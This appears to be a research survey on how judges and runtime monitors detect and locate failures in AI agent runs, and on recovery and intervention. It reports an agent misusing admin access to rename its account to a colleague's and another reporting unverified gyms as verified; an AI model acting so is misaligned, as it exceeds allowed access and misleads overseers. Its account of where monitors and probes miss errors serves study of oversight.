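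On the longest quarter of runs within each dataset, accuracy on step labels fell by 4 to 13 percentage points, and accuracy on the first error fell by 11 to 22. Gemini 3 Flash lost fairly little accuracy with thinking turned on and much more without it. This comparison is more informative than one between different domains, but it doesn't isolate length, because failed runs were longer than successful ones in three of the four datasets. A judge that finds no error in an error-free run gets full credit for the first error, so a judge that tends to label steps correct would score lower on the long runs even if it located errors there equally well. The runs are also short compared with those in TRAVERSE, with averages of about 3 to 16 steps.

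Annotators for both benchmarks could see suggestions from language models, though in TRAVERSE this may have applied only to the science runs. Seeing these suggestions could make models look like better judges than they are. To check, Fan and colleagues had other people relabel 100 runs without suggestions. The new labels matched the originals on 84.1% of steps, compared with 89.1% agreement between the original annotators, so the suggestions probably had only a modest effect.

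### Newer judges

The models in the TRAVERSE table are no longer the strongest available. Shen and colleagues included several newer models among the judges they used to label first mistakes. They mixed ten successful runs in with the failed ones and didn't say which were which.

| Labeller | Failed runs flagged | Successful runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 46 of 47 | 8 of 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 46 of 47 | 8 of 10 |
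| GPT-5.5 | 36 of 47 | 4 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 19 of 30 | 0 of 10 |
| Human annotator | 23 of 30 | 1 of 10 |

The GPT-6 models flagged nearly everything. They flagged all ten successful runs by a second, weaker agent. Claude Opus 5.5 again erred towards flagging too little, though under different conditions, since it read the same pages as the human annotator. Not every flag on a successful run is a false alarm, because such a run can still contain a real mistake. In Rahman and colleagues' data, 44% of the successful software runs contained one. But the human annotator found a mistake in only one of the weaker agent's ten successful runs.

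The newer judges also disagreed about where runs went wrong. Claude and the human annotator gave the same answer for 15 of 30 failed runs, which was more agreement than either had with any other judge. The two GPT-6 models matched each other on 52 of 57 runs, but they are so similar that their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

The GPT-6 labels came closest to the drops in the agent's chances of success, but the labelled step and the steps immediately before and after it accounted for only 16% of the total loss, compared with 4% for a random step. When Shen and colleagues ranked judges by agreement with other judges, GPT-6 Luna, a small model, came first, but it came only fourth when they ranked judges by the loss their labels captured. A benchmark based on judges' opinions could therefore favour a model that labels like the others over one that finds where the run was lost.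 The task was difficult partly because judges had to pick a single step, while in most of these failures the chances of success declined gradually rather than in one sudden drop.

Detection looks better on web tasks. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested judges on 292 runs by web agents, of which 32% succeeded. It measured AUROC, the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen successful run above a randomly chosen failed one. Unlike F1, AUROC doesn't reward a judge for flagging every run. GPT-5.6 with reasoning scored about 0.92, and so did the best of the fast models, which give a verdict without reasoning first. Unintended side effects were much harder to spot than failed tasks, and the fast models' F1 scores for them ranged from 6.5% to 35.3%.

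### Difficult runs or unfamiliar ones

These results show that judges have trouble finding where long, failed runs went wrong. They don't yet show that the cause is covariate shift between the judges' training data and derailed runs. Longer runs could also be harder to judge because they contain more text to search and more steps to choose from, and because they tend to come from harder tasks and less successful agents.

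Rahman and colleagues argue that length itself makes mistakes harder to locate, since judges did much better on the short science runs. But science also differs from coding in other ways. Their two coding domains don't fit a simple effect of length either. Failed command-line runs were longer on average than failed software runs (35 steps against 28), yet every judge located mistakes more accurately in the command-line runs. They also say that judges miss by the most on the longest runs within each domain, but the September 2026 version of their paper has only a placeholder for the figure that should show this. Even with the figure, the number of steps by which a judge misses would be a poor measure, because a judge that guesses at random also misses by more steps in longer runs. Two random steps are on average about four apart in a 12-step run and nine apart in a 28-step run.

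Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, cite an earlier analysis of web-agent runs with a similar pattern in detection. Three judges recognised 84% to 88% of the successes among the shortest third of runs, but only 18% to 48% among the longest. They caution that this doesn't show length alone caused the drop.

Whatever the cause, errors that vary from run to run can distort comparisons between agents. Developers sometimes measure a judge's sensitivity $s_0$ (the share of successes it recognises) and specificity $t_0$ (the share of failures it recognises) on one set of runs, then use them to correct every agent's score. If the judge's true rates on a new agent's runs are $s$ and $t$, and the agent's true success rate is $\theta$, the corrected score is wrong by

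$$\frac{\theta(s - s_0) + (1-\theta)(t_0 - t)}{s_0 + t_0 - 1}.$$

Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.90 on short runs, but a sensitivity of only 0.40 on the long runs of an agent that succeeds half the time. Correcting the agent's score with the short-run rates gives a success rate of 20% instead of 50%. In simulations by Ameur and colleagues, having people check a random sample of each agent's runs removed nearly all of this bias.

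Other results suggest that judges have trouble finding the relevant evidence in a long record. *SAFARI*, which describes a judge that searches a run with tools, attributes part of the problem to "attention dilution" when a model reads the whole record at once. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) compared a plain judge with a structured analysis that used the same models, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1. The structured analysis named the faulty step correctly 28% to 31% of the time, compared with 2% to 4% for the plain judge. In *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), filtering out irrelevant details before GPT-5 read the run raised its step accuracy by 13.6 percentage points. The models could evidently find many mistakes that they had missed in the full record. But filtering might also make an unusual run look more ordinary, so these gains don't rule out covariate shift.

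The question is especially hard to settle for general-purpose judges because their developers don't publish the training data, so outsiders can't tell which runs are unfamiliar to the judges. A better test would keep the mistake where it is and change only the rest of the run.

In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) applied such a test to 311 runs from a text-based game. The benchmark's makers had inserted one error into each run, and in 310 of them the agent's written reasoning stopped right after the error, so a judge could find it by picking the last step with any reasoning. Two small models that Xu and Gao fine-tuned on the benchmark's labels reached at least 99.7% accuracy. GPT-4.1, without that training, reached 58.8%.

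The researchers then filled in plausible reasoning after the error. The fine-tuned models' accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points, and every answer that became wrong named a step after the error. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 lost at most 9 points, and one of the small models lost only 4.5 before fine-tuning. The mistake and its position were the same in both versions, so neither a harder mistake nor a longer run can explain the drop. The fine-tuned models had learned a pattern that held in their training data but not outside it.

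Scout was trained on mistakes that agents made on their own, so its training data shouldn't contain this clue. That is an advantage because inserted errors can be much easier to recognise. On another benchmark, Xu and Gao tested a simple classifier that was given only the words of one step at a time. It located 65.7% of inserted errors and 20.0% of natural ones, while GPT-4.1 located 48.1% of inserted errors and 54.5% of natural ones. Scout may still depend on patterns specific to the agents and harnesses in its training runs. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) reports that learned scorers for unfinished coding runs can be sensitive to a change of agent or harness.

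## Why monitors trained on ordinary runs can misread a derailed one

Monitors have to keep up with the agent, often scoring the run after every step, so many are small, fast models trained on past runs. After a run derails, they can raise false alarms even though the agent has recovered, or miss the problem when ordinary-looking steps depend on an earlier mistake.

### Classifiers, anomaly detectors and probes

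*EarlyEval* (2026) describes a classifier that predicts how a benchmark run will end, so that developers can stop it early and save money. The classifier learns from past runs with known outcomes, using features computed from each partial run. After every step of a new run, it outputs its confidence that the run will succeed and its confidence that it will fail, and the system stops the agent when either number reaches its threshold.

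Labels can also mark individual steps. The detector in *TrajAD* is a language model with four billion parameters that reads the history and outputs a verdict and the number of the first faulty step. *Divergent Paths* needs only a few labelled runs of each new task. An encoder turns every run into a list of numbers, and the system averages the lists of the successful runs and those of the failed ones. If a new run is at distance $d_s$ from the successful average and $d_f$ from the failed one, its predicted chance of success is

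$$\frac{e^{-d_s}}{e^{-d_s} + e^{-d_f}}.$$

A run at distance 1 from the successes and 2 from the failures gets 73%.

An anomaly detector learns only what normal runs look like, so it needs no examples of failure. *Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) trained one on 5,752 good runs. The detector compresses a run's steps into 128 numbers and then tries to reconstruct the steps from them. It reconstructs unfamiliar sequences worse than familiar ones, so a large error is a warning sign. It also checks whether the compressed run fits the task description.

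The monitor that Dubey (2026) describes in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* adds up evidence over several steps. It uses CUSUM, a standard method for detecting a change in a stream of data. Let $x_t$ be how surprising step $t$ is compared with healthy runs. In its usual form, the method keeps a running total

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - k)$$

and raises an alarm when $S_t$ exceeds a threshold $h$. The allowance $k$ lets ordinary surprise drain away. Suppose ordinary steps have a surprise of 1, $k = 1.5$ and $h = 4$. One strange step with a surprise of 4 lifts the total to only 2.5, and five ordinary steps bring it back to zero. But if every step has a surprise of 2.5, the total grows by 1 each time and sets off the alarm at the fifth step.

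A probe reads a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) took the activations $x$ at the last token of each action and trained a logistic regression probe, $\sigma(w \cdot x + b)$, to predict whether the run would fail, where $\sigma$ turns the score $w \cdot x + b$ into a probability. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) uses step labels instead. In each recorded run, the one failing step is labeled 1 and all the others 0, and the probe's answer is the step with the highest score.

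### How much a change in the data can hurt

A general bound applies to all these designs. Let $P$ be the distribution of situations and their correct labels in training, and $Q$ the distribution in use. Let the loss $\ell(z)$ lie between 0 and 1, for example 0 if the monitor is right about case $z$ and 1 if it is wrong. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] - \mathbb{E}_P[\ell] = \sum_z \big(Q(z) - P(z)\big)\,\ell(z) \;\le \sum_{z:\,Q(z) > P(z)} \big(Q(z) - P(z)\big) = \mathrm{TV}(P, Q).$$

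Only cases more common in use than in training can raise the error, and each adds at most its extra probability. The sum of those extra probabilities is the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no case in common. The error in use is therefore at most the training error plus this distance. (Training error here means the average error over $P$, not the error on the examples the monitor learned from, which overfitting can make too low.) With a 5% training error and a distance of 0.3, the monitor is wrong at most 35% of the time.

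The bound allows the monitor to fail but doesn't predict that it will. The distance measures how much the situations have changed, not whether the change matters to the monitor. If every derailed run contains an error message and no training run does, the distance between the two groups is 1 and the bound is useless. Yet a monitor that looks only at the latest command could be as accurate as before, or even more accurate, since an agent that repeats one failing command is easy to spot.

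A monitor can also have a low average error and still fail completely on derailed runs. Suppose it is wrong on 5% of ordinary steps, and 10% of the steps it sees in deployment follow a deviation. Even if it misjudges every step that follows a deviation, its overall error is only 14.5%.

Cao (2026), in *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents*, tested an outcome predictor on software agents that were not in its training data. The errors in its confidence usually differed little from one unseen agent to another, with a median difference of 0.018 for predictions of success and 0.039 for predictions of failure. The two persistent exceptions were GPT-5-mini, where the predictor was about 14 percentage points too confident when it predicted success, and Claude Opus 4.6, where it was about 11 points too confident when it predicted failure. A second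 benchmark did not confirm either exception. A new agent changes the monitor's data, but in this case the change did clear harm only for particular combinations of agent and predicted outcome.

### How small false-alarm rates add up

A monitor that checks every step has many chances to be wrong about a good run. If it raises a false alarm with probability $\alpha$ at each of $T$ steps, independently, the chance of at least one is

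$$1 - (1-\alpha)^T.$$

If a monitor has a 1% chance of wrongly flagging each step, and its errors are independent, it has a 63% chance of raising at least one false alarm in a run of 100 steps. If something unusual but harmless happens at step 50 and the rate rises to 5% for the remaining steps, the chance becomes $1 - 0.99^{50} \times 0.95^{50}$, or about 95%. To keep the chance at 5% over 100 steps, the developers would need a rate of about 0.05% per step. If that rate also rose fivefold after step 50, about 14% of good runs would set off an alarm.

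In practice, checks at successive steps are correlated, because the history barely changes from one step to the next. Ruan and colleagues give the example of two checks that each let 98% of successful runs through. Together they pass 98% if they stop the same runs, but only 96% if they stop different ones. Similarly, 100 checks that each stop 1% of successful runs could together stop anywhere from 1% to all of them. A developer has to measure whole runs to learn what share of successful ones the checks stop.

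Ruan and colleagues did this for a monitor with six checks, setting the thresholds jointly so that a chosen share of successful runs would pass all six. They also worked out how much data a guarantee requires. Even if the monitor stops none of $n$ successful test runs, the developers can be 95% confident only that at least $0.05^{1/n}$ of such runs would pass. Guaranteeing at this confidence level that at least 98% would pass takes 149 successful runs, and guaranteeing 99% takes 299.

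Runs that derailed and then recovered will usually be a small part of that sample. If 30 of the 299 runs are of this kind, the best possible guarantee for them is about 90%. Ruan and colleagues advise updating the probe and its thresholds with new labelled data whenever the distribution shifts.

The jump from 1% to 5% is only an illustration, but Advani's detector shows how something similar can happen. Its F1 score was 0.96 on runs of two to five steps but 0.87 on runs of eleven or more, where its precision also fell. Advani attributes this to the fixed 128 numbers, which can't hold a long sequence in full. The detector therefore reconstructs long but valid runs badly and flags them as faulty. A derailed agent that recovers takes extra steps, so the detector is more likely to misclassify its run in this way.

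### When the wrong step looks ordinary

When the flight-search agent typed "SEA" into the address bar, a monitor that read only tool names and typed text would have had little evidence of a problem. To detect the problem, it would have had to check whether the earlier selection had worked.

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) makes a similar point about skipped steps. Detectors that look for loops or odd sequences rely on failures changing the structure of a run, but an agent that skips a necessary step still produces ordinary text and tool calls.

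A monitor that adds up surprise across steps can still miss a derailed run. In the CUSUM example, one strange step followed by five ordinary ones leaves the total at zero, even though the agent may still be working from the false premise. Lowering the threshold would catch more of these mistakes but also cause more false alarms in runs that are unusual and correct.

Training labels can also cause a monitor to misread a run, even without any shift in the data. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026), on scoring the steps of mathematical reasoning, points out that later steps inherit an error, so their individual correctness is ill-defined. It therefore labels the whole history up to each step, marking it wrong if it contains any error. With such labels, the flight search would be marked wrong from step 3 onward, even after the agent had reopened the airline's site. A monitor that learned these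 labels perfectly would keep flagging the run after the agent recovered.

In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang, He and colleagues (2025) criticise the common assumption that everything after a first error is wrong, because models that reason at length often correct themselves. They used a language model to label where an error continued and where it stopped, then trained a seven-billion-parameter scorer on 1.7 million labelled examples. Their work is on mathematics, but a monitor for agents that repair files or reopen web pages also needs to distinguish errors that continue from errors that have stopped.

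### Where the faulty examples come from

A monitor's score depends heavily on how its makers obtained the faulty runs. The table also includes *Error Trace Regression*, a detector that uses the step number and how far the step departs from healthy runs to estimate whether a run is heading for failure.

| Work | Source of faulty runs | Main scores | Tests on new material |
|---|---|---|---|
| *TrajAD* | A model altered one step of a good run and wrote the rest | Macro-F1 81.8%, exact location 53.8% | A new domain, with the same kind of artificial errors |
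| Advani | GPT-5 inserted one to three bad steps; two outside collections of failures | F1 0.88 and 0.94; recall 0.86 and 0.92 on the outside collections | Failures from other sources, but no normal runs from them |
| *Error Trace Regression* | Not specified in its abstract | Sensitivity 0.81 | Not specified in its abstract |
| *Divergent Paths* | Agents' own failures | AUROC up to 0.95 | New tasks and models, and new benchmarks |

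TrajAD's artificial runs differ from natural ones because, after altering a step, the researchers told a language model to continue consistently with the error. An agent that had taken a wrong path therefore stayed on it, and the detector would have seen few if any runs in which the agent noticed its mistake and repaired it. In a third of the faulty runs, the agent completed the task and the only fault was inefficiency.

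Some of the errors may have been easy to guess. Models named the right step about 71.5% of the time, often without identifying what was wrong with it, so the researchers adopted the stricter exact-location measure. In the test on an unfamiliar domain, a detector trained on that domain did much better on this measure than one trained elsewhere (52.5% against 38.3%), but it was barely better at recognising faulty runs. The new domain therefore mainly hurt the ability to find the faulty step.

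Inserting bad steps, as Advani did, makes a run longer, and the detector may use the length alone as a clue. The two outside collections avoid that problem, but the one with 3,802 runs tests security under attack. Only the other, with 184 failures by teams of agents, is mainly about honest errors. Neither includes normal runs, so the recall figures come with no false-alarm rate, and a detector that flagged every run would score 1.0.

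Error Trace Regression's sensitivity compares with 0.47 for a method based on how improbable each step is. This is encouraging for measuring departures from healthy runs, but sensitivity does not measure false alarms.

The failures in *Divergent Paths* are the most realistic of the four. The researchers ran three models 50 times on each task and compared successful and failed runs of the same task. Training the classifier brought no benefit on unfamiliar benchmarks, and in one small test the trained classifier scored 0.687, compared with 0.740 for an encoder with random weights.

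A version of the classifier for unfinished runs stopped 45% of customer-service runs early at a confidence threshold of 0.9, and 84% of its predictions for those runs were right. On function-calling tasks, it stopped 37% of runs early, and 90% of those predictions were right. On medical diagnosis, its predictions were no better than chance at any threshold, though it also stopped fewer runs.

### Recognising a hard task instead of a failing run

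Even natural failures can give a misleading score if a test mixes easy and hard tasks. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent attempts two software problems ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that uses only each problem's failure rate, and nothing from the individual runs, gets an AUROC of 0.90 over all 20 runs. Within either problem it gets 0.50, which is chance, because it gives all ten attempts the same score.

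The researchers found that more than 99.93% of the comparisons behind the usual AUROC are between different tasks or agents. They then tested examples of all three monitor designs on repeated attempts by the same agent at the same task:

- *EarlyEval* reached up to 0.72 over all runs before the agent had done anything. Within a task it scored 0.49 to 0.52 after one step, and still less than 0.58 at the end of the run.
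- Dubey's anomaly detector scored 0.44 to 0.55 over all runs through the first thirty steps. Later it reached 0.55 to 0.57 within a task.
- Probes on two models averaged 0.509 and 0.513 within a task during the first ten turns.

A monitor that has mostly learned which tasks are hard will barely react when an agent derails on an easy one. This problem differs from covariate shift, and collecting more ordinary runs wouldn't necessarily fix it.

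Ruan and colleagues' probes seem to contradict this, with an AUROC of up to 0.86 after the first round. But their test pooled runs from different tasks, and the probes may have partly detected which tasks were hard from the start. On an online-shopping benchmark, the AUROC for one small model rose from 0.59 in the first round to 0.90 in the third. Task difficulty alone doesn't easily explain that rise, since each run's task stays the same, although some runs had ended by the third round, which may have affected the result.

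Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also found that prediction can improve during a run. Among 63,657 runs that lasted at least ten turns, a classifier's score within a task rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten. Prediction was also easier for weaker agents. Across 17 models, the score was 0.832 for the weakest and no better than chance for the two strongest.

These results suggest that monitors don't get steadily worse as a run moves away from their training data. Later steps supply more evidence about the outcome, which can outweigh any loss from unfamiliarity. The score combines both effects, so the results don't show that unfamiliarity is harmless.

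### Probes on long and unfamiliar text

The clearest evidence that a shift can break a probe comes from *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026). Its probes were built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, not an agent's honest mistakes, but its tests isolate a large increase in text length, which also happens in agent runs. The short requests had fewer than 10,000 tokens, while the long ones buried a request in whole collections of code.

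| Probe | Missed, short text | Missed, long text | False alarms, long harmless text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention, trained on short text | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention, also trained on long text | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Highest average over a short window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Highest single tokens, 20 detectors | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |

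Averaging fails because it dilutes the signal. If 100 suspicious tokens each add 10 to the total score, they raise the average by 1 in a text of 1,000 tokens, but by only about 0.001 in a text of 900,000. An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token, but one trained on short text had nearly the same problem.

Taking the highest score avoids dilution but risks more false alarms. The probe in the last row caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of the harmless texts, probably because at least one high score is likely among hundreds of thousands of tokens. Averaging scores over short windows before taking the highest worked much better. Kramár and colleagues got similar accuracy by training on long text, but at 22 times the training cost.

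An agent's history can also contain text that the monitored model didn't write, such as another model's steps or a summary. The evidence on this is limited. The conference abstract listed under *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* reports that probes trained on synthetic data to recognise high-stakes conversations had a mean AUROC above 0.91 on varied real-world data.

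In *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) tested probes for spam and honesty detection. They found that adding training examples written by a language model could help about as much as doubling the number of real ones, but that adding too many hurt performance. These results don't show how a probe behaves when an agent continues from a faulty history.

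### The missing before-and-after comparison

*Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) comes closest to testing one scorer before and after a mistake. Its two case studies plot several models' scores for each step of a mathematical solution and mark the first error. One scorer, which learned to rank steps from final answers, could give high scores after a fatal error. The scores from the paper's own method dropped at the error and stayed low. But two chosen examples can't establish a general pattern, and scores should stay low only if the solution never recovers.

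None of these studies compares one monitor's accuracy before and after a deviation in the same agent run. The evidence that a deviation makes a monitor less accurate is therefore indirect and comes from tests on new domains, new agents and longer texts. Researchers could test the effect directly by copying a clean run, then adding a few harmless but unusual steps to one copy and ordinary steps of the same total length to the other. They could then continue both copies with the same correct steps or the same mistake. More false alarms or more missed mistakes in the unusual copy would show that the deviation itself had made the monitor less accurate.

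## When agents recover alone and when to step in

After a monitor raises an alarm, the agent may still repair the error by itself within a step or two, and interrupting it may derail a run that would otherwise have succeeded. Developers therefore need to know how often agents recover alone and whether stepping in does more good than harm.

### How often agents repair their own errors

Duan and colleagues built ReInBench, the dataset that includes the Delta flight search, to measure recovery in ordinary runs. It has 1,259 runs with 1,403 errors. In 986 of the runs, agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Kimi K2.5 worked on desktop tasks, such as editing spreadsheets. In the other 273, an agent using GPT-5 used websites.

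Two language models independently marked the errors in each run. Each error has a recovery criterion, which describes the visible state that would show the error was gone. The agent counts as recovered at the first step that meets this criterion. Three researchers checked every label and reread the whole run together when the models disagreed. Repeated failed repairs count as part of the same error, but an error that comes back after a successful repair counts as a new one.

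The agents repaired 659 of 1,202 errors on desktop tasks (54.8%) and 66 of 201 on websites (32.8%). The median repair took two steps on desktop tasks and three on websites, but the slowest took 78 and 48. In 172 of the 725 repairs, the agent showed no sign of noticing the error other than fixing it. For example, an agent might keep switching between two product pages after it has all the information it needs, then pick the right product.

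The gap between desktop tasks and websites may come from how the runs were produced and annotated. The web runs used a different model and harness, and their records contain no screenshots, so annotators had to confirm repairs from text alone and may have missed some.

The three desktop models differed in how many errors they made as well as in how many they repaired:

| Model | Errors per run | Share repaired | Unrepaired errors per run |
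|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.93 | 45.6% | 1.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.01 | 65.9% | 0.35 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.79 | 60.9% | 0.31 |

Kimi repaired a smaller share of its errors than Sonnet 4.5 but left slightly fewer unrepaired, because it made fewer errors overall. On tasks where all three models made errors, the shares repaired were 43.8%, 64.4% and 52.7%, so the newer Claude model's lead over the older one isn't due to easier tasks. All three models are now well behind the best available, so current agents may recover more often.

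Duan and colleagues also argue that recovering from one error helps an agent recover from the next. After an agent had repaired an error, it repaired 76.0% of later errors of the same type but only 47.5% of those of a different type. However, some types are easier to repair than others, and a type the agent has already repaired once is more likely to be an easy one. The repair rate for same-type errors would therefore be higher even if the agent had learned nothing.

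### Why a repair doesn't always save the task

Of the 727 ReInBench runs with errors and a recorded result, agents completed the task in 60.0% of those where they repaired every error, 18.0% where they repaired some and 20.6% where they repaired none. The last two figures are not a fair test of whether partial repair helps, because a partly repaired run must have at least two errors, while a run with no repairs may have only one. Repairing every error also gets harder as errors accumulate. At a repair rate of 55% per error, and if repairs are independent, an agent repairs both of two errors 30% of the time and all of four errors 9% of the time.

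ReInBench's repair rates are compatible with Rahman and colleagues' 30.5%, because ReInBench measures local recovery and the 30.5% is task recovery after a first mistake. Rahman and colleagues also define a mistake more strictly, leaving out temporary problems such as needless switching between product pages.

Feedback from the environment may help explain why task recovery was 72% in the software runs but only 19% in command-line work. In 76% of the software cases, agents didn't catch the first mistake by reasoning alone, so they often depended on a failing test to expose it and a passing test to confirm the repair. In command-line work, agents usually noticed the mistake but had less feedback for repairing it. When no error was visible, agents caught their first mistake in only about one run in seven. The two domains also differ in difficulty, so feedback may not explain the whole gap.

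Agents can also ignore feedback. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, 68 of the 95 failed runs contained evidence of the error before the failure, and agents acted on it in only 7. In 19 runs, an agent acknowledged the evidence but carried on as before. For instance, one verifying agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. These numbers overstate how often agents ignore evidence in general, because the sample excludes runs in which an agent used the evidence and succeeded.

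### Predicting which errors will last

If developers could recognise most short-lived errors as they happen, they could save their interventions for the rest. Duan and colleagues built ReCoF to predict whether an agent will repair an error, based on the task and up to five recent steps, ending with the error.

ReCoF combines two sources of evidence. Several small classifiers, trained on past errors, each give a score $p_j$ for how likely the error is to last. They use numerical representations of the text and screenshots. A language model, GLM-5.3-Flash, also reads the recent steps and gives a verdict $a$, which is 1 if it expects the error to last and 0 if not. Leaving out some scaling and an adjustment for the agent's model, the combined probability is

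$$\sigma\Big(b + v a + \sum_j \big[w_j + (2a-1)\,u_j\big]\,p_j\Big),$$

where $\sigma$ turns the total into a probability and training sets $b$, $v$, $w_j$ and $u_j$. The verdict changes how much each classifier counts. If $w_j = 2$ and $u_j = 1$, the classifier has a weight of 3 when the language model expects the error to last and 1 when it doesn't.

Duan and colleagues compared ReCoF with GLM-5.3-Flash alone and with four existing monitors they adapted to the task (AgentForesight, Sentry, PrefixGuard and Wink). The table gives their Macro-F1 scores.

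| Agent's model | ReCoF | GLM-5.3-Flash alone | Best adapted monitor | Lasting errors that ReCoF caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.5% | 68.8% | 66.3% | 74.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.2% | 72.9% | 72.9% | 64.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 73.0% | 61.7% | 55.4% | 58.9% |

The test set has only 238 errors, and ReCoF's scores varied by two to three points between training runs, so its lead on Sonnet 4.5 could easily be chance. The adapted monitors were also at a disadvantage because they were built for other purposes. The agent went on to repair about 30% of the errors that ReCoF predicted would last.

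ReCoF also takes the step where the error occurred as an input. In practice, a detector would have to find that step first, and judges are poor at this. Duan and colleagues didn't test any interventions, so it's unknown whether acting on ReCoF's predictions would improve results. An agent that can't repair an error alone may not be able to repair it with a hint either.

### Waiting, warning and undoing the last action

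The simplest response to an error is to wait and see whether the agent repairs it. In ReInBench's desktop tasks, at least half of the repairs came within two steps. If an error is still there after that, the chance that the agent will ever repair it is at most about 38%, down from 55% when the error occurred. A developer could therefore let the agent continue for two or three steps and intervene only if the error remains.

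In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a system steps in. They trained a small critic model to predict failure from an agent's steps. When the predicted chance of failure exceeded 60%, the system intervened in one of two ways. In the rollback condition, it undid the agent's last action, restored the environment and let the agent try again. In the warning condition, it let the action stand and added a warning that failure was likely. Each run had at most 15 actions and three interventions.

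The agents did household tasks in the ALFWorld simulator and answered questions from GAIA and HotPotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents. The table gives success rates with the critic's original confidence scores. Recalibrating the scores didn't change the overall pattern.

| Benchmark | Agent's model | No intervention | Rollback | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 53.3% | 51.3% |
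| HotPotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% | 67.3% |
| HotPotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.0% | 34.7% |
| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 14.5% | 8.9% |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 23.3% | 23.3% |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 13.3% | 12.2% |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 7.9% | 8.6% |
| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 15.8% | 15.3% |
| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 16.6% | 15.3% |

Interventions never helped on the two question-answering benchmarks, and they lowered MiniMax's score by 26 to 35 percentage points. The only clear gain was 2.8 points for Qwen in ALFWorld, where it nearly always failed anyway.

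The critic had a high AUROC of 0.94 on tasks it hadn't seen, but that score pools steps from 21 different tasks, so it may partly reflect the critic's ability to identify hard tasks. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues point out that knowing which tasks are hard is more useful before a run, for deciding which model to use or whether to attempt the task at all.

Better timing would have helped only a little. In a comparison on HotPotQA, Qwen succeeded 57.0% of the time with no intervention, 51.0% when the critic chose when to roll back its actions, and 49.0% when the system rolled them back at random moments about as often. Most of the harm therefore came from the interruptions themselves. Nearly all of the harm came from interventions in the first two steps, when the agent already had the right answer. After a rollback, it often abandoned that answer and started an unnecessary search, which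 triggered further interventions.

More detailed warnings did not reliably work better. When the agent's own model replaced the generic warning with a specific explanation of the problem, Qwen's success rate on HotPotQA rose from 49.7% to 54.0%, still below its rate without intervention. MiniMax's fell from 36.7% to 24.7%.

Vasudev and colleagues summarise the trade-off with three rates. Let $p$ be the share of runs that fail without intervention, $r$ the share of those that intervention rescues, and $d$ the share of successful runs that it spoils. The change in the success rate is

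$$p\,r - (1-p)\,d,$$

which is positive only if $p > d/(r+d)$. They recommend measuring these rates on about 50 tasks before using any intervention. In their ALFWorld pilot with Qwen, $r$ was about 12% and $d$ about 56%, so intervention would help only if the agent failed more than 82% of the time. It failed 89% of the time, and the rule correctly predicted a gain. But the size was off. In the full test the agent failed 94% of the time, which should have meant a gain of about 8 points with the pilot's rates.

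Agents often get different results on the same task without any intervention, which can distort the measured rescue and disruption rates. Suppose an agent succeeds 10% of the time on every task and the intervention does nothing. Comparing one run with the intervention and one without it on each task would still show a rescue rate of about 10% and a disruption rate of about 90%. Both rates would come from chance alone, although the net change would correctly average zero. A pilot should therefore also run the agent twice without intervention to see how many results change by chance.

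### Going back further, or starting again

Undoing one action can't help if the mistake came earlier. A system can instead restore the agent and its environment to just before the first mistake, if someone can find it. The language model that annotated the 95 failures in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* judged that restoring the agents' own state would have been enough in 35. It attributed 56 to a fault in the plan, the task description or a rule for when to stop, which a restored agent would repeat. No one reran the agents to check, and the judgement may be too pessimistic because an agent that chooses partly at random might make a better plan on its second try.

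Telling the agent to make a new plan has the opposite weakness, since it leaves the false belief in place. In 34 of the 95 runs, some response followed the error, usually a retry or a new plan, but none fully removed it. Typically the agent changed its next action but kept the belief that had caused a loop, and the loop came back in another form. All 95 runs failed, so the sample excludes any cases in which replanning worked.

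A rollback does not undo changes an agent made outside the restored environment. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent its remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Restoring the agent's history would remove its belief that it had asked Alex, but its account would still have the wrong name.

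A restored agent may also repeat an action that has already taken effect, such as a payment. Ordinary software guards against this by attaching a key to each request, so that the server ignores a second copy. But after a rollback, the agent's model writes the request again, and the new version may not match the original's key.

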